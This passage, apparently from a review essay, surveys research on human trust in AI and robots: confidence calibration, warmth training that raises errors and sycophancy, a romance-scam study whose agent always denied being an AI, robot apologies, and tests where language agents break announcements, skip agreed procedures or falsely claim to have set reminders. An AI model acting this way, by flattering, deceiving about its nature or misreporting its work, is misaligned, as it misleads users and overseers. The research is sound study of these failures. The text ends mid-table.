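The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers give some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares these probabilities with people's confidence in the answers and measures two gaps. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the probabilities the model assigns to them. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

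People who read models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations further increased their confidence, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Like the captcha animation, a long explanation looks like the product of careful work but takes a machine almost no effort.

The researchers then adjusted the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. People became better at telling which answers to believe, rather than just warier of all of them.

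This is the best evidence among these experiments that wording can improve the calibration of trust. Such wording helps only to the extent that the model's internal confidence predicts whether it is right, which may vary with the model and the subject. It also depends on the developer, because a user who reads "I am certain" can't tell whether the developer tied the phrase to a probability or chose it because customers like it.

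### Warmth and accuracy

Many developers now train chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this training changes more than tone. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o make the chatbot's replies warmer while preserving their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

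The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The increase given in the paper's abstract is 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions was 7.4.

The increase also depended on what else users put in their messages.

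| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the study's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and then agrees.

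To check whether retraining alone caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so warmth itself seems to be responsible. All the warm models except the smallest did almost as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

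Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback. It may arise because people often soften the truth in their writing to be kind, so a model that learns the kindness also learns the softening. If so, different training data might help. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried this for a related problem in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They report that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into producing harmful output, although Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies, and this reduced successful attacks across four models. It may therefore be possible to make models warm without making them less safe, but Cheung and Yang did not test factual accuracy.

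On current evidence, a user choosing between a model and a warmer version of it would do better to choose the original. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the models' answers and did not measure whether users trusted the warmer versions more.

### Flattery and trust

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Given questions from people seeking advice, the models endorsed what the person had done 49 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

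Agreement that comes so easily is weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks they were equally likely to be right or wrong in a quarrel. Even if a model sided with everyone who was right, it would also side with about half of those who were wrong, so its support should raise that person's confidence that they were right only from 50 to 66 percent.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then compared sycophantic advice with advice that disapproved of what the person had done. In two, participants imagined a quarrel like those from the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote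 a message to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. They rated its competence 6 to 8 percent higher and its integrity 6 to 9 percent higher, and they were 13 percent more likely to say they would come back. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". There was no neutral adviser for comparison, so part of these modest differences may reflect distrust of the critical adviser rather than extra trust in the sycophantic one.

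Warmth of tone had much less effect. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers varied the style of the replies as well as their content, making some friendly and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style alone had no significant overall effect on trust or on how far the advice swayed people. This suggests that in a single exchange, agreeing with people increases their trust more than a friendly tone does, though tone could still have an effect over weeks of conversation.

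In the other experiment with imagined quarrels, participants who believed an AI had written the advice trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but the advice changed both groups' judgement of the quarrel by about the same amount. People's ratings of how much they trust a machine can therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

Sycophancy makes customers come back, so companies have little commercial reason to remove it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces probably won't solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

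### Trust with no trustworthy intent behind it

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting scams, whose operators set out to exploit trust, whereas flattering chatbots are not usually built to harm their users. In these scams, someone befriends a stranger online, builds emotional closeness over weeks or months, and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of the interviewees about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for instance to translate messages or draft replies.

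In the experiment, 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were people, but one was a language agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. The researchers instructed the agent never to reveal that it was an AI. Their software broke its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation after long silences.

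At the end of the week, participants rated the agent higher than the human partner on overall trust (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). They also rated the agent higher on *reliableness*, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.076).

Each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46 percent) installed the agent's app and four (18 percent) installed the human's. In an exact paired test, this difference is significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may explain part of the difference.

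The human partners were also not a strong comparison. They were university employees with six hours of training who chatted as part of their job, whereas real scammers have months of practice and far more at stake. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that language models are better than criminals at winning trust, but it does show that a machine can win a good deal of trust without being trustworthy. The agent's family, job and interest in the participant's day were parts of a script for gaining influence over the participant. After the researchers revealed the truth, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

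Asking the agent directly did not reveal that it was an AI. The same participant became suspicious and asked whether it was using AI to reply. It said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. Gressel and colleagues later asked three models with the same instructions five versions of the question, 20 times each, and all 300 answers were denials. Newer models may behave differently.

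Software that scans messages for abuse did no better. The researchers ran three widely used filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and the filters correctly flagged none of them. One filter did catch 98 percent of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The early stages of a romance-baiting scam consist of friendly messages that a sincere friend might also send.

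### Which signals track reliability

A signal tracks reliability when it is harder for an unreliable machine to give than for a reliable one. Of the features on Michael and Salice's list, reputation fits best, because it is a record of what the machine has done. Coordination and predictable movement fit in part. A robot that takes a toy from John's hand and drops it in the box is doing its share while he watches, but this gives him little evidence about whether it will help tomorrow. Whether gaze fits depends on how the robot works. If its cameras are in its eyes, its gaze shows what it can see, but eyes drawn on a screen can point anywhere, regardless of what the cameras detect.

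Expressed uncertainty tracks reliability when developers tie the words to the model's internal confidence. Otherwise, it only raises or lowers reliance. Apparent effort and long explanations are easy for any machine to produce, so they mostly raise persistence or confidence without indicating performance. Sustained attention like the scam agent's is no more informative. Flattery is misleading, since people trust a sycophantic adviser more when they should trust it less. Warmth is also a reason for less trust if it comes from the kind of training that Ibrahim and colleagues used, although the evidence that a warm tone by itself raises trust is weak.

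Even when a model's expressed confidence matches its own probabilities, it may not indicate whether the model will keep a promise. Steyvers and colleagues tested answers to questions, where those probabilities give some indication of whether the model is right. A chatbot with no scheduler could be highly confident that "I'll remind you tomorrow" is the right thing to say, yet be unable to send the reminder.

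## Experiments on broken promises and the repair of trust

Researchers use the term "trust repair" for whatever an agent says or does to regain trust after letting someone down. For example, an assistant that promised to remind a user about the rent but didn't might say, "I'm sorry, it won't happen again." Researchers have mostly studied four things an agent can say: an apology, a denial of fault, an explanation of what went wrong, or a promise to do better.

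Whether an apology or a denial repairs trust better may depend on why the agent failed. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) starts from a study in which Peter Kim and colleagues showed people job interviews with accountants who had supposedly filed a wrong tax return, either because they didn't know the rules (a competence violation) or on purpose (an integrity violation). People trusted the accountants accused of not knowing the rules more if they apologised, and those accused of doing it on purpose more if they denied it. One explanation is that people can still think well of a mathematician who gets a simple sum wrong, but they consider a student who cheats in one exam a cheat, so admitting to dishonesty does more damage than admitting to a mistake.

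### A robot that breaks its word

To see whether the same holds for robots, Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play ten one-minute rounds of a game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Both players shot asteroids for points. Occasionally, one player received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Participants scored about 90 points when they blasted the asteroids and 58 when they immobilised the opponent, so immobilising was mainly a way to annoy the other player.

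Before the third round, Echo told the participant that neither of them would gain from immobilising the other, and added, "I promise I won't immobilize you." It then immobilised the participant during that round. It exclaimed to half of the participants that it had hit the wrong button, and gloated to the other half. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pushed the button. In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could retaliate.

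| Echo's reaction | What Echo said afterwards | Participants who retaliated at once | Average trust rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Apology | 14% (3 of 21) | 3.5 |
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Denial | 29% (6 of 21) | 2.7 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Apology | 30% (6 of 20) | 2.9 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Denial | 60% (12 of 20) | about 3.2 |

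(The last rating is worked out from other averages that the researchers give.)

Participants were most likely to retaliate when Echo gloated and then denied everything. Yet they seem to have trusted that version about as much as the others, and the apology clearly raised trust only when Echo had blamed the wrong button. Someone can punish a robot and still expect it to behave from then on. Participants also rated their trust after seven more rounds, during which Echo received another power-up and used it on the asteroids, and by then most of the anger had probably passed. Those who had heard Echo gloat retaliated at 45 percent of their first chances but at only about 19 percent of their later ones, close to the 21 percent among those who had heard the excuse.

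After Echo gloated, people who heard it admit "I promised I wouldn't, and I did" agreed more strongly that it had lied to them (6.5 out of 7) than people who heard it falsely deny pushing the button (about 5). Although these ratings favor a false denial, Sebo and colleagues advise against using one, partly because Kim's study found that a denial backfires once people learn it was false.

The excuse about the wrong button was also false. Echo was programmed to immobilise everyone, and one sentence that took no effort to say determined whether people saw this as a mistake or as bad faith. Any operator whose agent has deliberately broken a promise would want to call it a mistake, so users have little reason to believe this excuse unless they can check it.

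Twenty participants felt they had also promised not to immobilise Echo, and many of them had said so aloud. Of the 20, 18 never immobilised it, even though Echo had broken its own promise, compared with 32 of the other 62 participants. People chose whether to make this promise, so those who did may have been more cooperative to begin with. But if a robot's promise can lead a person to make one in return, the person may keep theirs even when the robot breaks its own.

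### Human and robot partners

People may forgive a robot more easily than a person, at least when money is at stake. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues gave 44 participants $50 each. In each of five rounds, the participant lent up to $13 to a partner, either a person in another room or a humanoid robot on a nearby desk. The partner said how much it would return, then ran through a virtual maze collecting valuable boxes.

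In rounds three and four, the partner let the participant down in one of three ways: it ran into buildings and missed boxes; it collected mostly red boxes, whose value it did not have to share; or it performed well but returned less than it had promised. It returned the same amount in all three cases.

Participants' ratings of their partner's ability, goodwill and integrity fell after the violations, then partly recovered when the partner made amends in the last round. The ratings were no lower for robots than for people, but participants lent more to the robot than to the person after the violations.

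There was also weak evidence that simply keeping the money hurt a person's reputation for integrity more than a robot's, while running badly hurt the robot's more. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought a robot could betray them. If so, by Baier's test, they were relying on the robot rather than trusting it. However, the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the study underpowered, with about seven people for each combination of partner and violation. The robot also moved and talked beside the participant while the human partner was out of sight, which might be enough to explain the larger loans.

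### When to apologise

An apology may work better if the robot waits to give it until it next needs the person's trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested this in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* by having people follow a guide robot through a simulated office online. In one group the robot went straight to a meeting room, and in the others it wandered around another room first. Then a fire alarm went off, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or follow the signs to another exit about as far away.

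In the fire, 71 percent of participants followed the robot if it had earlier gone straight to the meeting room, compared with 24 percent if it had taken the detour and said nothing. Neither an apology on arrival at the meeting room nor the promise "to be a better guide next time" made a significant difference. But when the robot apologised during the fire, or promised to be a better guide "this time", people followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had taken no detour. Robinette and colleagues conjecture that people discount a promise about next time because there may not be a next time.

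The evidence for waiting is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise did significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between the late and early apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). These results describe people who were paying attention, because the researchers excluded the 29 percent of participants who could not pick out what the robot had said and analysed the remaining 319.

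A speech bubble reading "This exit is closer" also regained people's trust. The claim wasn't really true, because the two exits were about equally far away, but participants didn't check it. Believing it did them no harm, since either exit would do. In a real fire, a robot that had just got lost could lead people the wrong way with the same message.

### After a lie

Robinette and colleagues cite a trust game between people in which a promise to improve led players to forgive a partner's honest mistake, but not deliberate deception. A machine that has deceived someone might therefore best repair trust by letting them think it made a mistake.

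The results from Sebo and colleagues are consistent with this. The more strongly participants agreed that Echo had lied to them, the less they trusted it (r = −0.56). Among those who heard an apology, participants agreed less strongly that Echo had lied when it had blamed pressing the wrong button than when it had gloated. But if an apology works by passing off a deception as a mistake, it leaves people worse informed than if they had stayed suspicious.

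### Repeated failures

Many machines that fail once will fail again, and later failures test whether repaired trust lasts. In Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), 100 people each checked ten boxes that a virtual warehouse robot brought them. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each mistake, depending on the group, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it, promised "I'll do better next time and get the right box", or said nothing.

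What the robot said made no significant difference to how much trust people lost after any of the three mistakes, though groups of 20 were too small to detect anything but a large difference. Promises worked better on people who liked the idea of working with robots, but only after the second mistake, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

Esterwood and Robert (2023) used the same task with 400 people in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*. Apologies and denials worked better the more a person had believed beforehand that the robot could feel things, and they kept working after repeated mistakes for people who believed this strongly. The effect of promises did not depend on this belief. In another of their experiments, which the University of Michigan School of Information describes in *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three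 mistakes, and none of the four strategies fully restored their opinion of it.

The university presents this as a problem for robot designers, which it would be if the robot had since improved. But a robot that keeps making mistakes is less trustworthy than it first seemed, so people who had expected it to be nearly perfect were right to end up trusting it less.

A promise to improve can raise trust in a robot, but it can make things worse if the robot fails again. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), a robot's words and gestures repeatedly failed to match. Trust fell significantly when the robot made a promise and broke it, compared with when it gave only a general apology. This seems to conflict with a study by Karli and colleagues, in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation of the failure did. Tabatabaei, Kostakos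 and Johal (2026) discuss both studies in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* and point to repeated failures as the likely reason for the difference.

Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a physical robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Participants' opinion of the robot fell less when it failed three times in the same way than when it failed in three different ways, perhaps because people can learn to work around a predictable fault. Participants also preferred a robot that acknowledged its failures, even if it could only say that something might have gone wrong.

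### Why the results conflict

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 experiments with a total of 3,763 participants. On average, robots' attempts to repair trust had a statistically significant effect compared with saying nothing, but Esterwood considers the effect too small to matter in practice. Apologies and explanations worked best.

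The average effect of a robot's apology on trust can be small even when the effects vary widely between experiments. Esterwood and Robert reviewed earlier experiments for their 2022 paper and found three in which an apology restored trust, three in which it didn't, and one in which it did harm.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers measure. Robinette and colleagues recorded a single decision, made under pressure within seconds of the robot's message, and found a large effect. Esterwood and Robert asked people to rate their trust after each mistake and found a much smaller one. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the measures explain the gap, but Sebo's and Alarcon's experiments show that ratings and behaviour can diverge even in the same people.

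The kind of failure and the robot's excuse for it also matter. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports Bai and Chen's finding that a robot that had strayed from a person's directions regained the most trust by blaming outside causes and the least by admitting to a lack of integrity. Yet Echo got its lowest rating when it called the button a mistake and then said "It wasn't my fault." It gave no other cause and contradicted what it had said a minute earlier, so people may accept an outside cause only when the robot names a plausible one.

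The word "apology" also means different things in different experiments. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that it won't happen again, and a request for forgiveness. The warehouse robot only said it was sorry for getting the wrong box. Echo said it was sorry, admitted fault and added "It won't happen again," so Sebo's experiment cannot show whether people responded to the apology or to the new promise in it.

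### A new promise after a broken one

An agent that says "It won't happen again" after breaking a promise is asking the user to believe another one. A machine benefits from being forgiven and can easily say these words whether or not it can improve. A language model can also produce all six parts of an apology in seconds, tailored to the user, even if nobody has fixed the fault.

Suppose the warehouse robot picks the right box 95 percent of the time if engineers have fixed it and 70 percent of the time if they haven't. If it would make the same promise in either case, the promise is no evidence that it has been fixed. Two right boxes in a row are 1.8 times as likely from the fixed robot, and ten in a row are 21 times as likely. In Esterwood and Robert's experiments, the robot brought two right boxes after each of its first two promises and then a wrong one, so someone who took the two right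 boxes as proof of improvement would have been wrong both times.

In the experiments by Sebo, Robinette, and Esterwood and Robert, what the robot said did not affect how it later behaved. Echo used its next power-up on the asteroids whether it had apologised or denied wrongdoing. The warehouse robot made its mistakes at preset points, and the exit the guide robot recommended was as good as the other one. These experiments show whether trust returned, but not whether people were right to trust the robot again. To test this, researchers could secretly fix half of the robots, have all of them apologise, and see whether people went back to the fixed ones.

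People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a promise. In an earlier experiment, Esterwood and Robert found that promises improved people's view of a robot's goodwill but not of its ability or integrity, and believing in a robot's goodwill is of little help to someone who needs it to deliver the right box.

Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot is good at repairing trust but cannot improve its performance, people will trust it when they shouldn't and may get hurt. Their own results make it more tempting to rely on repair instead of improvement, because a designer can make apologies more effective by making the robot seem to have feelings.

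Actions give people better evidence. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or didn't react. A correction shows that the robot can at least do the task now. The rent assistant could likewise say that it had no scheduler last time but has one now, then show the user the new reminder in the calendar.

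A machine can also avoid some failures, and the need to apologise for them, by checking a request before agreeing to it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that checks requests for false assumptions. When told to put a toy in a cup, the robot measures both, finds that the toy is 7.2 centimetres wide and the cup's opening is 4.5, and says that the toy won't fit.

Compensation can also help repair trust, depending on what it covers. Paying the late fee for a missed reminder costs the operator the same whether or not it has fixed the fault. An offer to cover future late fees is stronger evidence of a fix because, like the guarantee in the trust game, it would cost the operator more if the fault remained.

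## Tests of whether language agents keep their word

To test whether a language agent keeps its word, researchers compare what it said with what it did, usually by reading the log of its actions. If a user asks for a rent reminder, for example, the agent can fail in three ways. It can promise the reminder but not use the scheduler it has, promise the reminder when it has no scheduler, or report that it has set the reminder when it hasn't.

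In each case the user expects a reminder that won't come, but the remedies differ. An agent that ignores its scheduler has to start using it, while an agent without one has to get one or decline the request. A false report is the easiest failure to catch, because it already conflicts with the log.

### Announcements the models did not make

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six one-off games with two to four other players. Each model read the rules, what it had "publicly announced" it would do, and what the others had announced, then chose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios.

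But the researchers had assigned these announcements to the models, so that every model would face the same combinations. They also told each model that its goal was to maximise its payout. A model might read that it had announced a catch of two fish, but nothing in the prompt suggested that it should keep to that number.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own too. Vanberg's experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because his participants mostly did not treat someone else's promise as binding on them.

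A useful baseline for the 56.6 percent is a model that ignores its announcement and always makes the same choice in a given game. Three of the games offer two options and three offer six, and the researchers assigned each option equally often. Such a model would therefore depart from its announcement half the time in the two-option games and five times in six in the others, or 67 percent of the time on average. GPT-5-mini scored the same 67 percent, and the other models ranged from 29 percent (Qwen3-30B) to 68 percent (Gemini 3 Flash). Several models thus behaved much as they might have without seeing the announcement.

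The models' written reasoning also looks more like indifference to their announcements than a plan to deceive. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model departed from its announcement. For most models, the reasoning usually didn't acknowledge any conflict with the announcement, though the models may have left part of their reasoning out.

The models departed from their announcements in 73 percent of cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, and in 38 percent of cases where their gain would come at the others' expense. The two kinds of cases mostly arose in different games, however, so the gap is weak evidence that harm to the other players influenced the models' choices.

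### Announcements of their own

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after hearing the earlier ones, and then chose its action in private. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

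| Game | The difficulty | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill, so each pays for the others' expensive orders | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses unless someone bears a cost | 29% | 62% | 66% |
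| Public Goods | Contributions help the group but cost the giver more than they return | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The rates range from 0 to 98.6 percent, and no model is consistently reliable or unreliable. Llama, for example, broke nearly all its announcements in one game and a tenth of them in another.

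Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is weak evidence that it keeps its word, because it had nothing to gain by breaking it. A player there earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own effort. If everyone announces an effort of 5 and believes the others, keeping the announcement earns 5 and any lower effort earns less, so the announcement is self-committing. GPT-5.2 and Llama still broke some of theirs, which suggests that even a self-committing announcement from a model is not completely reliable.

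An agent can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 agents broke 97 percent of their announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last. By then they had mostly stopped promising contributions and were earning 5.03 each, almost exactly what players get when nobody contributes. Claude agents' rate of broken announcements fell from 100 to 8 percent, but their earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so they were also contributing more.

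Where agents broke the most announcements, they had privately planned over 90 percent of the breaches. An agent might write in its plan that it would say one thing and do another. The planning prompt may have encouraged this, since it contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 had planned less than 5 percent of its breaches.

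### A broken announcement that helps everyone

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke almost the same number of announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but with opposite results. In this game, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2.

| Orders | Each cheap diner gets | Each expensive diner gets |
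|---|---|---|
| Five cheap | 3.0 | |
| Four cheap, one expensive | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| Five expensive | | 2.0 |

A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only 1.2 of that, for a net gain of 3.8 whatever the others order. If all five switch, each ends up with 2 instead of 3.

The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99, so they cooperated despite announcing that they wouldn't. On Searle's account, "I'll order the expensive dish" isn't a promise here, because none of the listeners wants the speaker to do it. The rate of broken announcements is therefore a poor measure of harm unless researchers also record which dish the agents switched to.

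In groups that mixed models, some agents earned far less than others. A Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the others earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats other agents' announcements as binding and orders cheaply when they say they will, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. This explanation fits the finding that the Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

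But Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish among themselves, right after announcing the expensive one to each other. A tendency to order the cheap dish would explain much of the loss, even if the agents put no trust in announcements. The result may also depend on the mix of agents. In the paper's figures for groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 *more* than the GPT-5.2 agents.

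### From games between models to promises to people

The agents in these games had instructions to maximise their own payout, and no person was relying on them. Either condition could have greatly affected whether they kept their word. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment it usually cooperated with people, as it had promised. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference changed its behaviour, but they show that the model does not have a single promise-breaking rate that holds across settings.

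Shi and colleagues themselves warn against citing their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems, and newer models may behave differently.

The games show that a model may not do what it has publicly announced when its instructions and the payoffs favor doing something else. This is most relevant to agents that work for someone whose interests conflict with the listener's, such as a seller's agent bargaining with a buyer. An assistant has no incentive to skip a rent reminder, so if the reminder doesn't arrive, the cause is probably something else.

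Messages between agents can be somewhat useful even when their reliability is unknown. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had small models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging one-sentence messages usually made the rate of cooperation steadier from round to round. However, Lore and Heydari measured only steadiness, which would also be high in a group that always defects.

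### Agreeing to a method and using another

An agent may break its word just because keeping it takes more steps. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow a procedure they have agreed to, such as opening 50 files one at a time. In all ten of its default sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then handled the files in bulk. Across 60 default sessions with six models, no model followed the procedure.

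The default condition is hard to interpret because Shin only summarises its wording, as "check these files". If that was the whole instruction, a model that checked the files in bulk broke its own word but didn't go against the user's request. The results are clearer when the instruction included "do NOT batch read", since Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied every time and GPT-4o never did.

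Models also followed some kinds of procedure much more often than others. They recorded a reason for each decision in 97 percent of the sessions that required it, but scanned for and masked personal data before analysing a file in only 4 percent. Shin's explanation is that training rewards what appears in the answer, where a stated reason is visible but a masking step mostly isn't.

The habit was easy to interrupt, at least for a while. One corrective message produced compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Removing the tool for handling files in bulk raised compliance from 0 to 75 percent.

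Shin also asked nine people to judge, from the text alone, whether a model had followed the procedure. The majority of raters recognised none of the 15 sessions in which it had. Language models did a little better at the same task, averaging 40 to 53 percent correct where guessing would give about 33. Shin offers a proof that no reader can detect the gap from text alone, but the proof covers only behaviour that leaves no trace in the text. In practice, people should ask for the log. Shin worked alone and tested models that are now old, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

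### Promises that nothing can carry out

An empty commitment can be detected as soon as it is made, because the agent's set-up already rules out the act, whereas a broken promise comes to light only after the speaker has had a chance to keep it. Tang and colleagues call a promise *feasible* if the agent's tools and runtime let it do what it said at the right time. A promise can be infeasible because the agent lacks the means ("I'll email you the summary", with no email), won't be running ("I'll remind you tomorrow", with no scheduler), or has no way to pass the job to the person who would have to do it ("A colleague will call you back").

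For a promise to be kept, it must be feasible, and the agent must *anchor* it by calling, before the turn ends, the tool that will carry it out. Tang and colleagues check only that the agent called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would still pass.

They then give every reply one of eight labels. Most of them fit the rent reminder.

| Label | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
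| False claim | "Reminder set", with no tool call | Failure |
| Empty | "I'll remind you", with no scheduler | Failure |
| Unanchored | "I'll remind you", with a scheduler the agent did not call | Failure |
| Anchored | "I'll remind you", with the call that sets the reminder | Success |
| Done now | The agent finishes the job within its reply, as it might with a summary | Success |
| Deferral | "I can't send reminders, but you could set a phone alarm", with no scheduler | Success |
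| Over-refusal | "I can't send reminders", with a working scheduler | Needless refusal |
| Other | "What time would you like it?" | Neither |

The researchers sent 293 requests for later action to four small open models, Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9 percent of replies. Most of these failures were empty promises, and the rest (8.7 percent of all replies) claimed the agent had already done something. The models honestly declined in another 41.2 percent of replies, so they could give the right answer but did so inconsistently.

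The 45.9 percent failure rate depends partly on the choice of requests. Public chat logs contained almost no usable requests for later action, so Tang and colleagues wrote about half of the set themselves. The models failed on 52 percent of those but on only 26 percent of requests taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands. They failed most often on requests to remember something for next time, in 82 percent of replies. The automated checker also wrongly marked some replies as failures. After allowing for these errors, Tang and colleagues put the overall rate at 31.5 percent or more.

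GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4 percent of replies without tools and declined honestly in 82 percent. Across all the set-ups, it made no false claim of a completed action in 5,860 replies. It also judged the replies, including its own, so the gap between it and the small models may be somewhat smaller than measured, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

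Giving the small models a scheduler cut their failures to 14.8 percent. They called it in 54.8 percent of replies. Excluding replies that were really requests for more details, they failed to call it for 7.6 percent of the promises that required it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to do so for 1.2 percent, though it set up a reminder or other task in only 35 percent of replies, partly because it often asked a question first.

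Users often can't see whether an assistant has a scheduler. Suppose half of assistants have one, half have no tools, and all of them answer as these small models did. In 100 replies from each kind, about 55 of the 200 would have a tool call behind them and about 61 would be failures, so a reply that sounded as though something had been arranged would be wrong slightly more often than right.

### Three fixes and what they cost

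Tang and colleagues tried three ways to prevent these failures. The first was to tell the model facts about its runtime, for example that it runs only when the user writes. The second was to give it a card of instructions, under which it was never to promise a later action it had not scheduled. The third was to run their checker on each finished reply and have the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the effect on the small models in percentage points.

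| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
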